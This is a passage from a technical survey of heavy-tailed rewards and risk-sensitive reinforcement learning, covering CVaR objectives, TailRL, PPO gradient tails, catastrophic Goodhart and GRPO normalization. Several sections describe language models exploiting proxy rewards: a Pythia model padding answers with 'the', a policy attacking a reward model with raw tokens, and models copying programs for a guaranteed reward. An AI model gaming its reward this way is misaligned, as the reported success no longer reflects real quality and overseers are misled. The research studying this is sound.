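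A cap on the total return still leaves open when the agent should receive its reward. The classical solution adds a variable $z$ to the state, which records how far the total so far is above or below a target, and pays the agent only at the end. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, pay it at every step instead:

$$\tilde r = z_- - (r+z)_-, \qquad z' = \frac{r+z}{\gamma}$$

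Here $z_-$ is the shortfall, which is $-z$ if $z$ is negative and 0 otherwise. An agent 10 points short of its target that earns 3 gets a reward of 3, and once it reaches the target, further gains earn no reward. Without discounting, this is the same per-step reward that Mead and colleagues use to spread out a capped return. Muni and colleagues improve on this by learning values for all targets at once and choosing the best target afterward, so they need no running estimate of the cap.

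They also fix a theoretical defect in the older update, whose only solution among bounded value functions is zero everywhere, which gives the agent no information. The new update shrinks errors by the factor $\gamma$ each time and converges to the right values from any bounded starting point. In a small grid world, the agent lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each crater. With 5,000 grid values for $z$, one training run produced policies for every risk level. The more cautious policies took longer routes and entered fewer craters.

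The experiments cover only problems small enough to store in a table, and the theory requires bounded rewards. The grid has to cover every possible total, so a larger reward bound requires more grid points or wider spacing. If rewards can be as low as -200 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the grid has to span ±20,000, and 5,000 points would lie 8 apart. The limit on the resulting error in CVaR also grows like $1/q$, so the guarantee is weakest for the rarest bad outcomes.

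### Estimating losses beyond the data

To estimate the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases from 2,000 episodes, an agent has only two relevant episodes. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use less extreme losses to estimate the shape of the tail and extrapolate from there. Extreme value theory justifies this by showing that, for a wide class of distributions, the excess $Y$ over a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

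$$\Pr(Y > y) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale is $\sigma$, and for a power law $\xi$ is 1 divided by the tail index. At each training step, the algorithm

1. simulates episodes under the current policy and records the losses;
2. chooses a threshold $u$ with a series of goodness-of-fit tests;
3. computes $\xi$ and $\sigma$ from the mean and variance of the excesses;
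4. extrapolates to the CVaR of the worst fraction $q$, with $s = \Pr(\text{loss} > u)/q$, by the formula

$$u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1 + \frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right]$$

5. differentiates this estimate with respect to the policy's weights, holding $u$ fixed, and updates the policy.

If no threshold passes the tests, the algorithm averages the worst observed losses as usual. An earlier version found the gradient by changing each weight separately, which is impractical for a neural network.

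The formula requires $\xi < 1$, because otherwise CVaR is infinite. Fitting by matching the mean and variance requires $\xi < 1/2$, which means a tail index above 2. This excludes the infinite-variance losses for which extrapolation would be most useful. The estimator is $\hat\xi = \frac12 - \bar Y^2/(2S_Y^2)$ for excesses with mean $\bar Y$ and variance $S_Y^2$, so it is always below 1/2. Far out in the tail, CVaR is about $1/(1-\xi)$ times the VaR. At a tail index of 1.5, where $\xi = 2/3$, the true factor is 3, but the fitted factor is always below 2. The method would therefore tend to underestimate the worst losses, and the fit itself would not reveal the error.

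The first test used generalized Pareto losses with $\xi = 0.4$. Their scale depended on two policy parameters with a known optimum at (2, −1). With 2,000 samples per step, the method went from (4, −3) to about (1.99, −0.99) in 100 steps. Training on the observed worst 1% followed a similar path, so this test confirms that the gradient works but does not show an advantage over that baseline.

In the second test, a neural network hedged a call option over 63 trading days. The stock started at 100 and the option paid off above 140, so large losses came mostly from rare upward jumps in the price. Two policies trained on the worst 0.1% of losses, one with extrapolation and one without.

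| Hedging loss | Without extrapolation | With extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 100,000 ordinary paths | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 95th percentile, ordinary paths | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Mean, 3,000 extreme paths | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile, extreme paths | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum, extreme paths | 114.27 | 84.36 |

On the extreme paths, those in the top 0.1% of option payoffs, extrapolation cut the average loss by 43%, and the advantage persisted with training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths. Ordinary testing does not reveal this advantage because a difference of 7.5 on one path in 1,000 changes the overall mean by less than 0.01. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that the result does not imply an equal reduction in risk under the original market distribution. The simulated jumps are also lognormal, so all moments are finite and the test stays within the method's assumptions.

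The method also needs moderately large losses to learn from. If an option loses 200 once in 100 tries and otherwise loses nothing, all the excesses over a threshold are equal, so their variance is zero and the fit fails. Do and Nguyen's visibility condition for bandits concerns the same difficulty with gains.

### Rewarding rare successes

If someone can make many attempts and keep the best, as when a program generates 1,000 candidate solutions and a test picks the fastest, rare successes matter more than the average. The simplest way to favor them is to weight episodes by rank. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, sort the episodes in a batch by return and multiply each one's policy gradient by the slope $w'$ of a curve at its rank $u$, where 0 is the worst and 1 the best. One of their curves is

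$$w(u) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(u) + \lambda\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\lambda = 0.5$, an episode at the 5th percentile gets a weight of 2.0 and one at the 95th gets 0.39. At $\lambda = -0.5$, the weights are reversed and the agent is risk-seeking.

The table compares these objectives in the running example. In the last column, the prize is 50 instead of 200, so the rare-prize option is worse than the steady one on average.

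| Objective | Steady option | Prize of 200 | Prize of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Exponential utility, $\beta=-0.01$ | 1 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank weights, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Rank weights, $\lambda = -0.5$ | 1 | 6.8 | 1.7 |
| Average of best 5% | 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Exponential utility, $\beta=0.1$ | 1 | 154 | 9.1 |

An agent with any of the three cautious objectives rejects the rare prize even when it is better on average, while an agent with any of the three risk-seeking ones accepts it even when it is worse on average. Risk-seeking weights did poorly in tests on simulated robots. Markowitz and colleagues found that agents trained this way became "myopic", refining what already worked in a small part of the environment and neglecting the rest.

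Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, got better results from a different objective, TailRL. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that the policy earns more than $\tau$, with rewards between 0 and 1. The average reward is the area under this curve, and TailRL maximizes the area under its logarithm:

$$J_{\text{avg}} = \int_0^1 p(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad J_{\text{TailRL}} = \int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\,d\tau$$

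The derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$, so a reward level that the policy reaches once in 100 attempts gets 100 times the usual weight. With groups of $N$ attempts, the agent can only estimate a milder version of this weight. The next table compares it with the weight from directly maximizing the best of 16 attempts.

| Objective | Weight | At $p=0.5$ | At $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
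| Best of 16 | $16(1-p)^{15}$ | 0.0005 | 13.8 |
| TailRL, groups of 16 | $[1-(1-p)^{16}]/p$ | 2.0 | 14.9 |
| TailRL, unlimited attempts | $1/p$ | 2 | 100 |

Maximizing the best of 16 samples puts almost no weight on improving results that the policy already reaches half the time. TailRL keeps some weight on these results because its gradient sums the best-of-$k$ gradients for every $k$, each divided by $k$.

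In practice, the attempts that exceed a given reward level share the credit for it equally. If 15 of 16 attempts have a reward of 1 and the last has a reward of 5, all 16 share the credit up to 1, and the last alone gets the rest. The last attempt's weight is $1/16 + 4 \approx 4.06$, compared with $5/16 \approx 0.31$ under the average reward. A mistakenly high reward gets the same boost as a real success. In their experiment on making code faster, Ramasubramanian and colleagues measured running times in a simulator so that timing noise could not produce false speedups.

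Rewards also need a maximum, because without one $\log p(\tau)$ falls toward minus infinity as the threshold rises, and so does the integral. In the running example with a prize of 50, the best TailRL policy picks the rare prize 99% of the time. That policy makes sense for someone who can keep the best of three or more attempts, but for a single attempt it roughly halves the expected reward.

They compared TailRL with GRPO and RLOO, two standard methods that maximize average reward by comparing each attempt with others in its group. The largest differences appeared when good results were rare:

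- In text mazes, all three methods worked when the initial model often found the shortest path. When it did so in only about one attempt in 10,000, GRPO and RLOO did not learn reliably, and TailRL did.
- In a task of clicking the right place on a screen, TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate with one attempt. A model with 7 billion parameters trained with TailRL needed 4 attempts to match what the RLOO model achieved with 1,024.
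- In a task of speeding up programs, 2.1% of the initial model's attempts were both correct and faster than the original. GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original program, which guarantees a reward of 1. TailRL reached an average reward of 2.92, and its best of 1,024 attempts was 7.7 times as fast as the original on average.

In the last task, TailRL also achieved a higher average reward than GRPO and RLOO, even though those two methods optimize the average. Under GRPO and RLOO, copying most likely displaced the faster programs before the model had learned to produce them. Giving extra weight to rare successes can therefore be a good way to train even when only the average matters.

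Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, reward the best of $M$ choices for a different reason. Their objective, ReMax, concerns the agent's uncertainty about what each option is worth:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{A_1,\dots,A_M \sim \pi}\left[\max_m \mu_{A_m}\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is a possible set of option values, drawn from the agent's beliefs. In one of their examples, one option is known to be worth 2, and the other is worth 10 with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing. A policy that maximizes the ordinary objective never picks the second option. With two choices per round, the best policy picks it 31% of the time, because choosing the safe option twice adds nothing. If the second option can be worth at most 2, the best policy never picks it. Once the agent knows all the values, the best policy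 always picks the option with the highest mean, so exploration ends by itself.

The policy gradient weights each action by its expected improvement over the best of the other $M-1$ choices. The practical version, RePPO, allows fractional $M$ and worked best with $M$ between 1.2 and 1.4. On four small Atari-like games, RePPO beat a version of PPO that had the usual bonus for random behavior. On the survival game Craftax, it reached 11.87% of the maximum reward, compared with 11.85% for the best PPO version with such a bonus and 9.31% for PPO without one.

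RePPO may be more risk-seeking than its objective. It computes the improvement from individual returns, and an improvement cannot be negative, so unlucky returns do not offset lucky ones. The published formulas imply that an agent with an accurate critic and $M=1.2$, choosing between the steady option and a gamble with a prize of 50, would drift toward choosing each about half the time, although the ReMax objective with known values favors the steady option. The games in these tests offer no such gamble, so they would be unlikely to reveal this.

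### Does caution help or hurt exploration?

Markowitz and colleagues report that moderate caution improves exploration, which seems to contradict blindness to success. They trained two kinds of robot on three navigation tasks with obstacles, using five runs each. In five of the six combinations of robot and task, the agents at $\lambda = 0.5$ behaved more randomly, earned more total reward and had fewer accidents than PPO. In the sixth, the agents at $\lambda = 0.25$ did the same.

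The sign of the updates explains this. Most advantages are negative in bad episodes, so the update lowers the probability of the actions the agent took and spreads it over others, whereas in good episodes the update concentrates probability on what the agent already does. Randomness does not fully explain the higher reward, however, because a competing method, FOCOPS, kept its policies even more random and still earned less.

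The two findings are compatible because the weights and the tasks differ. Rank weights at $\lambda=0.5$ reduce the influence of good episodes, whereas CVaR training at 5% removes it. Rewards in the obstacle courses also varied between bad episodes, so the agent could learn from its failures, while most failures in the Guarded Maze looked the same. Even mild caution is likely to hurt when the value comes from a rare success. In a batch of 30 episodes at $\lambda=0.5$, the best episode gets less than a fifth of the average weight. In the running example, the steady option scores higher than the rare prize at any $\lambda$ above about 0.25.

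Extra weight on the best outcomes hurt the robots and helped the language models, probably because their returns varied for different reasons. The robots' obstacle courses changed at random between episodes, so the best returns often reflected an easy layout. TailRL compares attempts at the same problem with a fixed scoring rule, so a high reward reflects something the model did. Greenberg and colleagues built CeSoR on the same distinction, combining pessimism about the conditions the agent meets with openness to strategies that do unusually well. A designer who can separate these two sources of variation can be cautious about conditions and optimistic about strategies, but a single weight on the total return treats both alike.

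## Measurement studies: how heavy the tails are in gradients and learned rewards

In the theorems and simulations so far, researchers chose how heavy the tails were. In a real training run, they have to estimate this from data. They have done so mainly for the gradients that update an agent and the scores of learned reward models. Gradients can be heavy-tailed even when rewards are moderate. Reward-model scores have mostly looked light-tailed, at least on ordinary text.

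### How to measure a tail

The simplest measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and infinite for a power law with a tail index of 4 or less. The kurtosis of a sample is always finite, however, because for $n$ numbers it never exceeds about $n$. Kurtosis also doesn't distinguish heavy tails from rare prizes. The rare-prize option has a kurtosis of 98 even though its rewards are bounded.

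A quantile plot plots the sorted data against the values expected from a reference distribution. A straight line means the shapes match, and an upward bend at the right end means the data have a heavier right tail than the reference. The choice of reference matters, since exponential data bend upward against a normal reference even though they are not heavy-tailed.

The Hill estimator assumes a power law and estimates its index. Taking logarithms turns a power law into an exponential distribution, whose average gives its rate, as *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) explains. With the data sorted from the largest down, the estimate from the top $k$ values is

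$$\frac{1}{\hat\alpha} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}}$$

The standard error of this average is $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its value, even for a perfect power law. With 100 tail values from the Pareto reward with index 1.5, a 95% interval for the index runs from about 1.25 to 1.87.

Choosing $k$ is harder. A low threshold includes ordinary data that don't follow the power law, and a high one leaves too few values. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 selection methods. Analysts often plot the estimate against $k$ and look for a plateau, but there may be none. *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes* (2023) found no clear plateau, and the estimate from a related method rose from 1.28 to 1.67 when the threshold rose from the 80th to the 90th percentile.

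Adding a constant to all the data also changes the Hill estimate, as Belzile and Davison point out. For the same Pareto reward, adding 1,000 to every draw raises the estimate based on the top 0.1% of draws from 1.5 to about 11. This is awkward for reward models trained on comparisons between answers, because only the differences between their scores carry meaning, so the zero point is arbitrary.

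*Levy-stable distributions revisited* shows that samples from certain infinite-variance distributions give Hill estimates above 2, so an estimate above 2 does not rule out infinite variance.

A histogram is sometimes enough to show a heavy tail. In *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025), 10,000 draws from a distribution with tail index 1.5 reached about 400, while normal draws spanned less than 10. But if scores look normal except for one in 100,000 that is enormous, a sample of 30,000 will contain no enormous scores 74% of the time, and no estimator can detect them from such a sample.

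### Heavy-tailed gradients in PPO

The policy-gradient method PPO gathers a batch of experience and then takes many gradient steps on it. After the first step, the current policy $\pi$ differs from the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that gathered the data. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage $A$ by the likelihood ratio $\rho = \pi(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$, and it clips the ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2:

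$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

Most implementations also clip the critic's loss and the length of the gradient. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) suspected that all three tricks work mainly by controlling outliers. They removed the tricks and measured the kurtosis of gradient lengths on eight robot-control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator.

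On the first step of each batch, when every ratio is 1, the gradients of both the actor and the critic still grew more heavy-tailed during training. When Garg and colleagues divided the gradients by the advantages, the heavy tails disappeared, so the advantages were the source. Almost all the outliers were negative advantages. Returns became only slightly more heavy-tailed and value estimates showed no clear trend, which suggests that the critic's estimates were too high for actions that turned out badly.

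Early in training, the actor's gradients became much more heavy-tailed with each step away from the policy that had gathered the data, while the critic's became only somewhat more so. This increase came from the ratios, and dividing by them removed it. The increase was smaller late in training.

A simple case shows how this happens. Robot policies usually draw each action from a normal distribution. If the old policy has standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ and the new one has the same mean but a larger standard deviation $\sigma$, the ratio follows a power law with tail index

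$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 - \sigma_{\text{old}}^2}$$

Increasing the standard deviation by 10% gives a tail index of 5.8, and increasing it by 41% gives an index of 2, at which the variance is infinite. Because the reward does not appear in this formula, an agent whose rewards never exceed 1 can still have heavy-tailed updates.

Both sources of heavy tails affected performance. When Garg and colleagues trained the unclipped agent for 20 or 30 passes over each batch instead of 10, the ratios became more heavy-tailed, training became unstable and rewards fell, even though the policy stayed close to the old one in KL divergence. Clipping large negative advantages improved results on five of the eight tasks. However, they tuned the clipping threshold for each task to maximize performance, which favors the method.

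They then replaced all three tricks with the geometric median of means, which extends the median of means to vectors such as gradients. In place of the median, it takes the point with the smallest total distance to the block averages $\hat\mu_j$:

$$\hat\mu = \arg\min_{\mu} \sum_{j=1}^{b} \lVert \mu - \hat\mu_j \rVert$$

One block with a huge gradient can't move this point far. On seven of the eight tasks, the agent clearly beat the unclipped version and came close to standard PPO but did not surpass it.

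This is good evidence that outliers explain much of what the clipping tricks do, though perhaps not equally for each trick. In the large study of on-policy agents by Andrychowicz and colleagues, clipping the critic's loss made robots perform worse. PPO's objective also leaves outlying high ratios unclipped when the advantage is negative. If the advantage $A = -1$ and the ratio $\rho = 10$, the minimum selects −10 instead of the clipped −1.2, so a bad action that has become much more likely enters the update unclipped. The same clipping rule is still common in language-model training, where *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) says it is meant to keep the policy near the old one and to avoid samples with high ratios.

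### Catastrophic Goodhart

In training from human feedback, a reward model learned from people's judgments scores a language model's answers. Its score $U$ is a proxy reward, the sum of the true value $V$ and an error $X$. To limit the harm from errors, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$ and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

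Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed. For any reward target and any KL budget, some policy reaches the target within the budget while its true value stays close to the original model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of errors above it to $c/t$, without changing the relative probabilities on either side of the threshold. The average error rises by at least about $c$, and the divergence is at most about

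$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X > t)}$$

For a heavy-tailed error, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence falls toward zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose the error follows a Pareto distribution with tail index 1.5. Under the original model, an error above one million has a chance of about 1 in 1.8 billion. Raising that chance to 1 in 100,000 adds about $10^{-5} \times (3 \times 10^6) = 30$ to the average reward, because errors above one million average three million. The KL divergence from the original model is then about 0.0001 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Always choosing the better of two answers, which hardly anyone would call a drastic change, gives a KL divergence of 0.19 nats. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats could raise their average by at most 0.014.

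A language model can carry this out because its answer determines the reward and it builds the answer one token at a time, so any distribution over complete answers corresponds to some rule for choosing each next token. The argument holds even if errors depend on the true value, but only if the true value is light-tailed, so that a tiny divergence cannot change its average much. The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, which set out the argument earlier, gives no guarantee if the true value is also heavy-tailed.

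The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, so true value could still rise. They consider the failure more likely when developers hold the divergence near a fixed target. In one test, they trained the small language model Pythia 1B this way and added an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The model learned to fill its answers with "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. They had designed the error to be easy to find, and clipping the reward would have prevented the outcome.

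### When the errors are light-tailed

Under a companion theorem, if the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. With normal distributions, the best policy raises the average true value and the average error in proportion to their variances, by $\sigma_V^2/\beta$ and $\sigma_X^2/\beta$ respectively.

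Exponential tails are a borderline case that this theorem should exclude. If errors have an exponential tail with mean 1, the penalized objective has no finite maximum once $\beta$ is 1 or less. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, separate the cases for best-of-$N$ selection, where a model generates $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. They assume a bounded true value and an independent error. As $N$ grows, the average true value of the chosen answer

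- approaches the maximum if errors are normal;
- levels off below the maximum if errors have exponential tails;
- returns to the average of a random answer if errors are heavy-tailed.

Simulations show the predicted decline, though not always within the range of $N$ tested. Kwa and colleagues tried $N$ up to 65,536, and with most heavy-tailed errors the true value peaked at an $N$ of about 100 to 1,000 and then declined. Gui and colleagues found no decline up to $N = 512$ with errors from a power law with index 30, although in theory one must eventually occur. An experimenter who sampled only 512 answers per question would therefore have wrongly concluded that this tail was harmless.

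Independence is the weaker assumption, because reward models may well make larger errors on some kinds of answer than on others. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and errors are normal when true value lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors. (They put the limit of the true value at 0. It works out at 1, the top of that range, but their point stands, since with independent errors there would be no limit.)

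Selection can even do worse than chance. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normal but vary most for the worst answers, best-of-$N$ eventually picks the worst answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found the same effect where answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose that scores are normal in both groups, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and wrong answers. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly $n^\star$ answers, where

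$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2$$

If right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25, $n^\star$ is about 3,000. Raising the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.5 lowers $n^\star$ to 7. A modest difference in spread can therefore cause damage that one might attribute to a heavy tail.

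The tail matters more in some other theoretical work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines whether over-optimization is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when goal and gap are both light-tailed. This conclusion does not extend to every way of optimizing a proxy, because dependence reverses the outcome in Gui and colleagues' setting, where the errors are normal and therefore also light-tailed.

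### What the scores of reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's scores were approximately normal. Starling's scores had one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution. Their Hill plot settled near 0.20 for larger $k$, which corresponds to a tail index of 5. Kwa and colleagues judged the Starling result ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

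Random tokens don't resemble what a language model writes, so Starling also scored 16,000 short texts by the chat model Llama 2 7B. These scores were skewed left but otherwise roughly normal. The Hill plot never stabilized, as expected without a power law.

Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also searched for them directly, using an optimization method that changed tokens over 1,000 rounds to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored about 2.2, not far above ordinary text, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a policy could instead answer only with the chat model's highest-scoring one in 600,000 responses.

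These results are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in the two models, but Kwa and colleagues state several limits. They measured the tails of the score, while their theorem concerns the tails of the error. These could differ if heavy tails in the error and the true value cancelled out, which they consider unusual. Their search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Earlier research also found that optimizing reward models too hard lowers true quality, which their theorem rules out if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, but better searches might still find heavy tails, or the earlier reward models may have had them. Future rewards may also come from sources such as trading profits, whose tails are known to be heavy.

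Later measurements mostly agree. *BEACON* (2025) found that a Nemotron reward model's scores were roughly normal for both correct and incorrect answers, but warns that pooling many prompts can hide different patterns in individual ones. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined individual distributions of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores on competition mathematics problems. The bulk of the scores was skewed and had several peaks, but the top 20% fitted the tail of a normal curve in all nine additional examples. However, the top 20% is a broad definition of a tail, and a good fit there does not show that the normal curve still holds for scores as rare as one in 100,000.

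*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses a Hill estimate for each prompt to decide how cautiously to select answers. The scores lie between 0 and 1, and a heavy tail here means that many answers score close to the maximum. The estimates therefore can't be compared with a tail index for unbounded rewards.

Researchers can also check directly whether the highest-scoring answers are good, without measuring the shape of the tail. Gui and colleagues did this using public data covering 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. Failures among the highest-scoring answers were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test with up to $N = 256$ answers per mathematics problem, no reward model given both the question and the answer showed a statistically supported decline in accuracy as $N$ grew. On the harder problem set, a model given only the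 answers was most accurate at $N = 4$ and six percentage points less accurate at $N = 256$. This check requires knowing which answers are correct, and Gui and colleagues prove that results from a finite set of answers cannot guarantee improvement with a larger set.

### A penalty on rare, large changes

KL divergence is cheap to exploit because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a very large ratio on a very rare answer hardly counts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose Rényi divergence instead, which raises the ratio to a power $\alpha$ above 1 before averaging:

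$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

They consider rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as $e^{-(x/C)^\theta}$, up to a constant factor. These tails are heavy if $\theta$ is below 1. For any policy, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] \;\le\; C\left(2^{1/\theta}\left[D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + c_{\alpha,\theta}\right]^{1/\theta} + 2\right)$$

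where $c_{\alpha,\theta}$ is a constant. A fixed divergence budget thus puts a finite ceiling on the proxy reward. The bound is loose near zero, since it allows a gain even when the divergence is 0. For best-of-$n$ selection, it gives a ceiling that grows like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$.

Power laws fall more slowly than any tail of this form, so the theorem doesn't cover the earlier example with tail index 1.5. The table shows a direct calculation for that example. It gives the number of nats it takes to add at least 10 to the average by making errors above one million happen once in 100,000 answers, or errors above one billion once in 100 million.

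| Divergence | Errors above one million | Errors above one billion |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.00009 | 0.0000001 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.17 | 0.006 |
| Rényi, order 4 | 6.0 | 7.1 |

A Rényi divergence of order 2 penalizes the exploit much more, but the penalty still approaches zero as the threshold rises. In general, a limit on the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ bounds the mean reward if the reward has a finite moment of order $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. For a tail index of 1.5, this requires $\alpha$ above 3, so a developer needs some idea of how heavy the tail is before choosing the penalty.

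The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential function of its reward. Under a Rényi limit of order 2, the factor rises only linearly above a cutoff, so doubling a reward far above the cutoff roughly doubles the factor.

Zhang and colleagues compared Rényi penalties with a KL penalty on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They note that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. They evaluated the results with a stronger reward model that wasn't used in training. Under the KL penalty, the evaluation scores rose at first and then collapsed while the training reward kept climbing. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the evaluation scores rose and leveled off. All runs used the same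 penalty coefficient, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

A second experiment did not build in a heavy tail. A policy learned to attack a reward model by sending it raw tokens without the prompt, and the tokens did not have to form sensible text. With KL regularization, the scores developed a heavier right tail than a normal distribution, while scores from a separate reward model first rose and then fell. The target was an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the same model whose top scores on mathematics answers had fitted a normal curve. This is limited evidence of a truly heavy tail, since an exponential tail would also be heavier than a normal one. But the change matches what happened to PPO's gradients, whose tails grew heavier as the policy moved away from the one that had gathered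 the data. Measurements on the original model's answers can therefore miss a heavier tail that appears during optimization.

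## Training experiments with language models: outlier rewards and open-ended scores

Developers train language models on both bounded and unbounded scores. A checker for mathematics answers gives 1 or 0. A reward model trained on human judgments gives a number with no fixed limit, as does a test that measures how many times faster a generated program runs than the original. Many training runs use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a 2024 method that replaces the critic with a comparison among several answers to the same prompt.

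### What one outlier does to a group

For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ their standard deviation. Every token of the answer gets this advantage. Because of the division, the units of reward don't matter, and no single reward can have unlimited influence.

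The exact limit follows from two facts. The advantages in a group add up to 0, and their squares add up to $G$. If one answer has advantage $a$, the others add up to $-a$, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at $a^2/(G-1)$. Hence

$$a^2 + \frac{a^2}{G-1} \le G, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |a| \le \sqrt{G-1}$$

As one reward grows, its advantage approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$ and every other advantage approaches $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$. For 16 answers these limits are 3.87 and −0.26. (Pop-Art's bound has the same form, with $1/\beta$ in place of $G$.)

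Suppose a model writes 16 programs for one task, and the reward is the speedup. Eight programs run as fast as the original and eight run twice as fast, so their advantages are −1 and 1. If one of the faster programs instead has a measured speedup of 120, its advantage is 3.87, the seven programs that run twice as fast get −0.24, and the eight with no improvement get −0.27. The update then discourages doubling the speed almost as strongly as it discourages no improvement. If the 120 is a measurement error, the model learns almost nothing useful from the group, whereas a real 120 would at least let it learn from an excellent program.

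Group normalization also reverses the choice in the running example. Suppose a model has two strategies for answering a prompt, one with the steady option's rewards and one with the rare prize's, and uses each half the time. The push toward the rare-prize strategy is proportional to the sum of the advantages of the answers that used it. With groups of 16 answers, this sum averages about −7.7 in the 92% of groups without a prize and about +1.9 in the other 8%. The model therefore moves toward the steady strategy. A larger prize would not change this, because the winning answer's advantage is already close to its limit. If the model uses both strategies equally, the average push favors the rare prize only when groups have roughly 700 answers or more, enough for three or four prizes per group.

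Pop-Art and return-based scaling also divide by a measure of spread, but they preserve the order of the two options because they use long-run statistics, so wins and losses have nearly the same divisor. GRPO computes a new divisor for each group, and groups that contain a prize have the largest divisors.

### Protecting the rest of the group

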